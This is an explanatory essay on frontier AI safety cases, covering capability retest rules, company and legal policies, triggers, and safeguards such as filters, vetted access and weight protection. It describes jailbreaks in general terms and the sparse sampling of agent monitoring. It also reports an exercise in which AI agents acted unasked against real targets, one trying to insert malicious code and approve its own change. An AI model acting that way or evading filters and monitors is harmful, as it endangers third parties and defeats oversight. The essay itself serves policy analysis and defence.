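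This comparison covers only the tools that evaluators know about and use well. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy changelog that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Omitting a good tool can make a large difference. The Naptime scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one kind of software flaw 14-fold. Success rates and task lengths are different measures, but if g were 14 in the example, the 12 months would shrink to about three weeks.

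The lag of open-weight models is the time they take to match a score that a closed model reached earlier. AISI's latest estimate for cyber capabilities was four to seven months. A lag measured on benchmarks can look too short because distilled models do disproportionately well on them, or too long just before a strong open release. If the lag is shorter than the lead time, attackers will have a comparable open model before the developer finishes protecting its own model.

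A short lag can also make a developer less cautious. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company judge that a release adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few protections. Thinking Machines made a similar comparison between its Inkling models and existing open ones.

Information about incidents comes from abuse reports, security companies and the developer's own monitoring. Painter suggested in early 2025 that developers might have to base some of their triggers on incident reports or measures of use, because test tasks were getting harder to make. A single confirmed case of the model doing something it supposedly can't do refutes the inability claim. A period without reported incidents is only weak evidence for the claim, since attackers may not have tried, or may have run a copy that the developer can't see.

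The table turns these measurements into a routine. It is a proposal, and a developer should adjust the intervals to its own lead time.

| Indicator | How often | Who measures it | Result that requires action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the threshold | Every three months and for each new model | Evaluation team, with an outside check | Time left is no longer than the interval plus the lead time | Start the replacement |
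| Rate of growth | With each new model, released or not | Evaluation team | Doubling time is shorter than assumed | Recalculate the time left and test more often |
| Cost per success | Every three months | Evaluation team | Less than five times the attacker's budget | Start the replacement |
| Expert help needed | Every six months | Outside laboratory | A beginner succeeds with publicly available help | Withdraw the claim for beginners |
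| New tools | Monthly | Engineers who did not design the original test | Gains exceed the allowance | Withdraw the claim until a full retest |
| Open-weight lag | With each major open release | Government institute or outside evaluator | Lag is shorter than the lead time | Plan protections outside the model |
| Incidents | Continuously | Abuse team, reporting to the safety officer | One confirmed case | Withdraw the claim |

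The people who take these measurements shouldn't answer to the manager responsible for the product's launch date. The company should also name the person who acts on each result, because a measurement that goes only into a quarterly report may arrive too late.

### What a sudden jump does to the rule

The retest rule assumes steady growth, but scores can rise much faster than any reasonable doubling time would predict. The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 requires models to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1 percent, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart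 But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Someone who started from 1 percent in March and assumed scores would double every four months would have predicted 4 percent by November. Doubling every two months would have given 16 percent. Reaching 70.3 percent took more than six doublings in eight months, about one every six weeks. These figures don't show whether the rise came in one step or several.

The scoring scale is part of the problem, because a model with four of the five skills a task requires may still score close to zero, and its score may rise sharply when it gains the fifth. A score near zero is therefore a poor measure of how far the model is from success. Evaluators can reduce this problem by scoring the steps of a task separately. The difference between the two setups also matters, because someone who saw only the standard result would have thought that the model still failed almost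 a third of the test.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous ability, and skill at hacking or biology may grow more smoothly. But developers can't rule out a jump in those skills either. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its argument about misaligned models.

A developer can add an allowance for a jump, J, to the formula:

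time left = d × log2(T / (g × J × C))

In the example with four-month doubling, a jump of up to about 2.4-fold would still leave the required seven months. A fourfold jump would leave four months, exactly the lead time, so the developer would have to start on the replacement immediately. An eightfold jump would put the model at the threshold with no warning.

Testing every month instead of every three months would raise the largest tolerable jump from 2.4-fold to 3.4-fold. Having the replacement ready in advance, while still testing every three months, would raise it to 4.8-fold. Preparation therefore helps more than frequent testing when jumps are the main worry. The developer also has to test each new model before staff or customers use it widely, since a jump is most likely when one model replaces another.

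### Retesting and margins in company policies

Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer, meaning that warning signs should appear early enough to leave room for a sixfold increase in the scale of training. Anthropic reports that within a year it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, and dropped the sixfold figure because its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence.

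Both changes had good reasons, since a hurried test can miss an ability and a precise margin is of little use if nobody can measure it. But the longer interval used up three more months of whatever time was left, and the company also became less specific about how much time it needed.

The current version of the policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks. If a developer relied on the regular reports alone, up to seven months could pass between the date one report covers and the publication of the next. With a four-month lead time, the claim in the example would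 need more than 11 months, leaving less than one month to spare.

Google DeepMind comes closest to the retest rule. Its framework, last updated in April 2026, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For each level, the company sets an alert threshold meant to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress is fast enough to make the safety buffer too small, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

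This definition covers the retest interval but not the lead time. An alert that came three months before the critical level would meet the definition, but a developer that needed four months to build its protections would finish them a month late. The framework also lets the company wait until a model reaches the critical level to choose specific protections, because the company can't always foresee which will be appropriate. It can delay an outside release until the protections are ready, but this is harder if the model is already in use and new tools have made it more capable.

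Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if capability gains could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. After each round of post-training (the later stage in which developers refine a model), it checks general benchmarks for such gains and may also run a lighter set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

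OpenAI links its testing to development and deployment. It uses automated tests, which can keep up with its frequent releases, and periodically checks them with more thorough studies. This suits the company as long as the thorough studies happen often enough to catch a faulty automated test. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it.

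Of the twelve company policies that METR compared in 2025, nine addressed how often to test, but only seven addressed elicitation. A company that tests on schedule can still underestimate a model if its evaluators don't draw out what the model can do.

### What the law requires

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company policies served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. The laws mostly require developers to have a procedure and report on it, and let them set their own thresholds and margins.

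The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, is the most detailed. Signatories choose trigger points in advance, such as a certain amount of training or a change in who can use the model, and run lighter evaluations at each one. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. The Code covers most of the retest rule, but it doesn't set the size of the margin or require developers to compare the estimated date with their lead time.

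The AI Act has an early trigger, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the legal criterion for high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model meets this criterion if its training computation exceeds a set amount. Developers can predict training computation easily and it is hard to dispute, but it is a crude measure of what a model can do, especially when much of the improvement comes from better methods.

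California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish and review it at least once a year. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Passing a capability threshold doesn't count as an incident under this law if the model hasn't caused harm or deceived its developer. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

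| Rules | When to assess again | Margin | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every three to six months, and for markedly more capable or riskier models | No fixed figure | Board, trust and staff; the public, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, and after substantial changes | Adjustable alert thresholds | Governments, if a critical level brings an unmitigated and material public risk |
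| OpenAI, April 2025 | During development and for each covered deployment | Conservative bound for models that sandbag | Internal safety group, leadership and a board committee |
| EU Code of Practice | At trigger points; reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions | Required, but with no set size | The EU's AI Office |
| California | As the developer's framework provides | None prescribed | Office of Emergency Services; the public, with redactions |
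| New York, from 2027 | As the developer's framework provides | None prescribed | A state office; the public, with redactions |

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework that covers California and EU legal requirements, including model reporting and incident response. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for OpenAI's internal decisions, so an outsider who wants to know what a test result will trigger has to read both.

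### Safety cases that developers update continuously

In most industries, engineers write a safety case before a system goes into use and seldom revise it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system to help AI developers revise theirs as models and evidence change. The approach is borrowed from self-driving cars, where engineers attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case. If an indicator leaves its permitted range, the software flags the claim attached to it and any claims that depend on that one. People then decide whether to repair the argument or withdraw it.

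For Heron, the invented coding model, the discovery claim depended on a price of about $10,000 per challenge. A continuously updated safety case would record that price every month. If a new tool cut the price to $2,000, the software would flag the discovery claim, then the claim about non-experts attacking a water company, and finally the claim that selling access poses no unacceptable risk. Without this link between the price and the claims, the evaluation team might record the new price while the published safety case stayed the same.

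The method makes written assumptions harder to forget, but it can't find an attack that nobody thought of or fix a poor test. If several indicators come from the same kind of proxy task, they can all stay within range for the same wrong reason. Semi-automatic updating could make a weak case look better supported, since readers may take a new date and new figures as a sign that someone has reconsidered the argument. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the soundness of the initial argument still matters most.

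Frequent revision also strains reviewers. If outside review takes three months and the safety case changes every month, each review will be out of date by the time it is finished. One solution is to let the software handle small changes and require a new review when a claim, a threshold or a permitted range changes. Google DeepMind similarly requires material updates to a safety case to go back to the internal body that approved it.

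### Early triggers and late ones

An early trigger is based on a forecast or on a failure to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, whereas a late one requires evidence that it has. OpenAI used both for Astra in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that after a few days of evaluations the company could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical level for hacking. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

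The early trigger was correct, but it came only 25 days before the confirmation. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development of a model at the Critical level until the company had specified suitable safeguards. By mid-August, when OpenAI had such a model, it was still rewriting that framework, according to Constantin, and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

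A false alarm can add that overhead, delay a release, or lead to filters that block biologists or security researchers from legitimate work. Repeated false alarms may also lead a company to move the trigger. Google DeepMind's framework lets it reset an alert threshold if the model turns out to be far from the critical level. Resetting is reasonable when the evidence is good, but a company that does it often can gradually lose its safety margin.

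A simple calculation shows how sure a developer should be before it acts. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of missing a real crossing, and p the probability that the model has crossed. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × F and waiting costs p × M, so acting is better when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds about 5 percent. With a threshold that low, the developer should act when it cannot rule out a crossing rather than wait for proof.

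However, a false alarm mostly hurts the developer, while much of the harm from a missed crossing falls on other people. If the developer bears only a tenth of that harm, it benefits from waiting until the probability exceeds 33 percent. It can delay that long without dishonesty, by asking for one more test or preferring the more reassuring of two measurements. This is a good reason to fix the trigger before anyone knows the result, and to have someone outside the company check the measurement.

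Late triggers are easier to verify because they rely on observed results rather than forecasts, and a company can't move them by changing its assumptions about growth. But when progress is fast, capability can grow a lot before a late trigger is met. One of OpenAI's definitions of the Critical level for AI self-improvement requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Three months at that speed would equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this definition a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists.

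Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, put the model below the company's research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the securities filing a day later reported that the threshold had been met. Both can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. The difference matters in practice because outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report becomes mandatory when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold.

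It is probably best to use both kinds of trigger, but for different actions. A forecast or an ambiguous test result can start work that is useful even if the alarm is false, such as extra testing and building safeguards. The developer can hold back the most burdensome restrictions until the evidence is stronger, provided the safeguards will be ready by then. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar structure. Its Tracked Capability Levels, introduced in April 2026, bring in lighter measures for risks that are significant but not yet severe. The table of contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists separate assessments against the tracked and critical levels.

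Crossing a threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. Under its original policy, the company promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. The current version commits it to delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The argument has some force, but under this policy a correct and timely capability measurement can still fail to delay a release.

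### Who else can see the readings

Anthropic must give the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, its policy was to give it to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, also receive the report. The trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. In a full review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and publish their comments, ideally within 30 days.

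Giving reviewers access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn what they saw. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of the assessment of its research. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on it, so readers can at least tell when they lack important evidence.

OpenAI began a different arrangement in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations that would work in a secure environment on the company's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors study alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so their presence doesn't necessarily let outsiders see the tests behind an inability claim.

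Painter warned in 2025 that companies might publish detailed evaluations that no technically skilled outsider reads closely. Regulators now receive some of this material, but they need staff who can tell whether a low score shows the upper limit of a model's ability or only what one team managed to get out of it. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a developer's tests on an open-weight model, but outsiders depend on the company for access to models it uses only internally, which may be its most capable.

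## Replacing an inability claim before it fails

Once a developer can no longer claim that its model is unable to help with an attack, it has to show that its safeguards will stop people from getting that help. The safeguards have to work on the day the claim ends, which is why the retest rule includes lead time. When Anthropic stopped ruling out that Claude Opus 4 could help with known biological weapons, it already had filters that checked conversations in real time. Anthropic's safeguards report from the same month also lists later review of conversations, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, threat intelligence, and a rapid-response procedure.

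Replacing an inability claim takes people as well as software. In the month before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on the model's safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

An inability claim about the model's own conduct is replaced by an argument from oversight, which says that people and programs watch what the model does and can stop it. To prevent misuse, developers rely mainly on filters, vetted access, usage limits and protection of the model's weights.

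### Safeguards against misuse

A filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main model and its answers, and blocks those that look dangerous. Fable 5's cybersecurity filters sort requests into four groups. Anthropic intends them to block everything in the most dangerous group, which includes ransomware and tools for hiding an intrusion, and also to block high-risk work that both attackers and security professionals do, such as breaking into a system to test it. The filters allow many lower-risk requests but block a large fraction of them as a "safety margin", and they also block some ordinary tasks, such as debugging.

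Filters mostly make misuse harder. Users can sometimes get past them with a jailbreak, an unusual prompt that tricks the filter or the model. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to make them hard to find. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its filters should have kept it from discussing. Weaker models could find the same flaws, so the method gave attackers little advantage. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

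Anthropic says the few answers that still get through in the Amazon case lack the detail an attacker would need. But a filter that stops 99 percent of attempts is generally weak against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts will probably succeed at least once. A filter therefore works much better if the developer also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

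Under vetted access, only people or organizations the developer has checked can use the most capable model. These users can do work that a filter would have to block, because the request alone doesn't show who is making it or whether the target's owner has agreed. Vetting is a real barrier to strangers as long as the checks work, but an outsider may steal a credential or get a job with an approved user. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models. According to ai.rud.is, they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

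Sometimes the developer can't make the necessary check. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

Usage limits cap how much one customer can request. They are meant to prevent misuse that takes many requests, especially distillation, which can copy a model's abilities without its filters. Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful distillation attack if they produce a real improvement in high-risk skills. An attacker with 100 accounts would need only 100 transcripts from each, which could look like normal use. Rescorla cites Anthropic's reports that Chinese AI companies disguised their queries by sending them through proxy networks and mixing them with harmless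 ones. One company's campaign involved more than 3 million exchanges, but OpenAI reportedly handled that many queries about every two minutes in 2025.

Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can connect suspicious requests made days apart. Customers who had arranged for it to keep none will lose some privacy.

Weight protection matters because a thief can run a stolen model without the other safeguards. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to the weights. It aims these measures at criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not at sophisticated insiders or at states with previously unknown methods of attack. It says no frontier developer can yet stop attackers of the latter kind. Mowshowitz considers this inadequate for a company whose best internal model would be extremely dangerous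 if stolen. Theft also becomes more attractive as filters, identity checks and defenses against distillation block easier ways to get a model's capabilities.

| Safeguard | What it stops | Cost to legitimate users | Barrier or friction | Legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Requests and answers that look dangerous | Refusals of harmless requests | Friction, which the developer can renew | Redaction |
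| Vetted access | Use by people without approval | Applications, delay and exclusion | Barrier, if the checks work | Tiered access to court files |
| Usage limits | Misuse that takes many requests | Interrupted work, and less privacy if the developer keeps logs | Friction | Limits on bulk copying |
| Weight protection | Theft of the model | Little for customers, slower work for staff | Barrier to most criminals, friction for states | Duties to delete copies |

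The legal counterparts differ from the AI safeguards. Redaction is easier than filtering, because someone filing a court document knows in advance which numbers to remove, whereas a filter has to work on text that nobody has written before. Deletion duties and weight protection are the loosest match. California can order a registered data broker to delete its copy of a record, but a thief who has a model's weights won't obey such an order, so the developer has to prevent the first copy.

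### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. Tests then showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. On April 7 the company announced that it would not release the model generally. Anthropic states in the system card that its scaling policy didn't require this decision. The policy sets no threshold for hacking, so a developer that watched only its formal thresholds would not have been prompted to withhold the model.

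Anthropic relied on a list of approved users and restrictions on their use instead of inability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited them to defensive cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

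By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organizations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before joining. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not repaired, so the extra time defenders get from restricted access is useful only if repairs keep up with discoveries.

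Anthropic expected that time to be short, predicting in the June 2 announcement that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months implied that an open equivalent would arrive even sooner, between August and November. In mid-August ai.rud.is published the opinion that one freely available model, GLM 5.3, was already as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.

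Restricted access was the main protection for nine weeks. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had built filters strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with new filters, and gave a small number of Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The US government learned of the Amazon jailbreak within three days. Anthropic says that government researchers who tested the filters before and after the repair agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

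Anthropic never released Mythos Preview itself to the public, and restrictions on access have continued after the emergency. In October it expanded its verification program for security professionals to three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Anthropic now uses filters on the public version and vets the people who use versions that do more.

### Inability claims inside a safeguard argument

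The AI Security Institute points out that arguments based on safeguards will usually still contain claims about inability. For example, a developer that relies on safeguards against misuse also has to show that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally, because vetting users gives little protection if the model itself might attack someone.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, relies on an inability claim about models the company had already replaced. It argues that these earlier models "lack the covert capabilities" to hide misaligned goals reliably, so people would have seen warning signs if the models had such goals. Since nobody did, Anthropic infers that its training methods tend not to produce such goals. It extends this inference to Mythos Preview, but less confidently because the model is so much more capable.

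In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using several models that had internet access and some safeguards removed. In ten of the runs, according to ai.rud.is, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used a second account to approve its own change. The models were carrying out a hacking exercise, so this doesn't show that they had harmful aims of their own, but nobody had asked them to attack those targets.

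Anthropic responded by raising its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Its monitors had examined only 0.2 percent of the kind of traffic in which the incidents behind the change occurred. If a monitor picks records at random at that rate, it has an 18 percent chance of examining at least one record from a run that leaves 100. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents and asked outside testers to adopt a set of precautions.

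Some inability claims are harder to notice because they concern other models. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the service passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This is safe only if Opus 4.8 can't give dangerous help or has its own filters to block it. Anthropic also wants Fable 5 to find software flaws that other widely available models can find, since attackers gain little from that. Which requests are allowed therefore depends on what those other models can and can't do, so the developer has to keep testing them.

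Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the same comparison. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. As other tools improve, even a filter that works perfectly prevents less harm.

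### Eleven months without biology filters

From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models to help improve them. The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed the gap, which covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, ai.rud.is and Mowshowitz all cite the report's figures.

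The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters had flagged, so nobody could notice a suspicious pattern. The companies that supplied the contractors were responsible for vetting them, and many could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers the filters were supposed to stop. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job through one of these companies.

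After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and staff had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

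The sample of 30 is the weak point because, by the formula for runs of failures, finding no clear misuse in 30 conversations is still consistent with a misuse rate of up to about 9.5 percent, or roughly 35 of the 378. The conversations that staff didn't read may all involve no misuse, but they came from the kind of job that Anthropic had identified as a route an attacker could use.

Anthropic also argued that serious help with a biological weapon takes weeks of repeated interaction, and that most of these conversations were short. This is another inability claim, since it assumes a few exchanges can't help enough to matter. Mowshowitz doubts this, because someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer. The contractors could also come back, and they averaged about 2,660 exchanges each.

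The company raised its February rating of the risk posed by known weapons from "very low" to "low" because the February report had not considered these platforms. It also said that other undiscovered gaps were now more likely.

A daily test would have caught this gap within about a day, provided that someone had included the contractor platforms in the list of routes to the model. Each day, a developer can send through every route a harmless message that should trigger the filter, and raise an alarm if the model answers. The developer can also record flags separately from the blocking, so that one setting can't disable both, and give every exemption an expiry date.

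### What safeguards cost honest users

Dangerous requests are rare, so even a good filter blocks far more honest requests than dangerous ones. Suppose ten requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 99 percent of them while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the rest. It would block about 10,000 honest requests to stop about ten dangerous ones. A wider safety margin would make the ratio worse.

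Many of the people blocked by filters are working to prevent the same dangers the filters are meant to prevent. Fable 5's filters will probably refuse to help a professional hired by a company to break into its systems, although Anthropic describes such work as routine. According to Anthropic's system card, the model's safeguards also block high-risk tasks in biology, and some people who need help with those tasks study diseases. Surden's least-constraint rule would let these people through and stop only attackers, but a filter often can't distinguish them from attackers. Vetted access handles this better, but only for people who have the time and standing to apply.

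Honest users also need to know when a safeguard is limiting them. Two days after Fable 5's release, Fortune (2026) covered a backlash over restrictions that Anthropic had not disclosed, and the company's change of course. Anthropic said the restrictions left "the vast majority of coding and ML work" unaffected. But a researcher who gets a worse answer without being told why may draw the wrong conclusion.

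Restricted access gives power to whoever chooses the users. By June, Anthropic had chosen about 200 organizations, though it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Several launch partners were among the world's largest technology companies, while a small competitor with its own software to secure had to wait. Girdner made a similar complaint about courts that gave remote access only to lawyers and officials.

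Anthropic has a good reason for starting with these partners, since it estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Repairs to their software also protect everyone who uses it. But that doesn't justify letting one company choose the partners indefinitely. Anthropic has itself suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run large security projects of this kind.

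### Whether guardrails stop the people who matter

Rescorla argued in July 2026 that it isn't practical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing AI models. He considers guardrails (filters and trained refusals) only "modestly effective" on models that a company hosts. Some jailbreaks are very simple, and researchers have got past several models' refusals by rewriting a request as a poem. A skilled attacker can also avoid the guardrails by running an open model, but has to supply the computers and accept slightly worse results.

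Rescorla is probably right about sophisticated users, but many safety cases concern less sophisticated ones. The AI Security Institute's example is a technical non-expert, and in its case on known biological weapons, Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups could already make them without AI. A filter that stops most amateurs can satisfy such a case even if a state could get around it. Mowshowitz mostly rejects Anthropic's assumption, because a model that makes a weapon much easier to build also helps groups that could have built it without the model.

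Records of real misuse give the reply some support. Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Some attackers evidently still use hosted models, where a company can detect them and close their accounts. But Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service, so these cases can't show how many others had already moved to open models.

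The reply will also get weaker as open models improve. Popular open models are already widely available with their refusals removed, so an amateur doesn't have to know how to remove them. Guardrails on a leading model therefore protect only against what that model can do and open models can't.

### What open weights remove

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these safeguards. People who run the model on their own machines can leave out the filters. Nobody vets them or limits and records their requests, and the weights are no longer secret. The training that makes the model refuse is still in the weights, but Rescorla reports that people can reverse it fairly easily with little loss of ability. Newer methods may also work on models that resist this today.

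If an inability claim about a hosted model fails, the developer can add filters, restrict access or switch the model off, but for an open model the only protections left are outside the model, such as screening orders for dangerous biological material. The developer of an open model therefore has to decide before publishing the weights whether the world could cope if the claim later failed. It can give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but only before publication, because attackers get the weights on the same day as everyone else.
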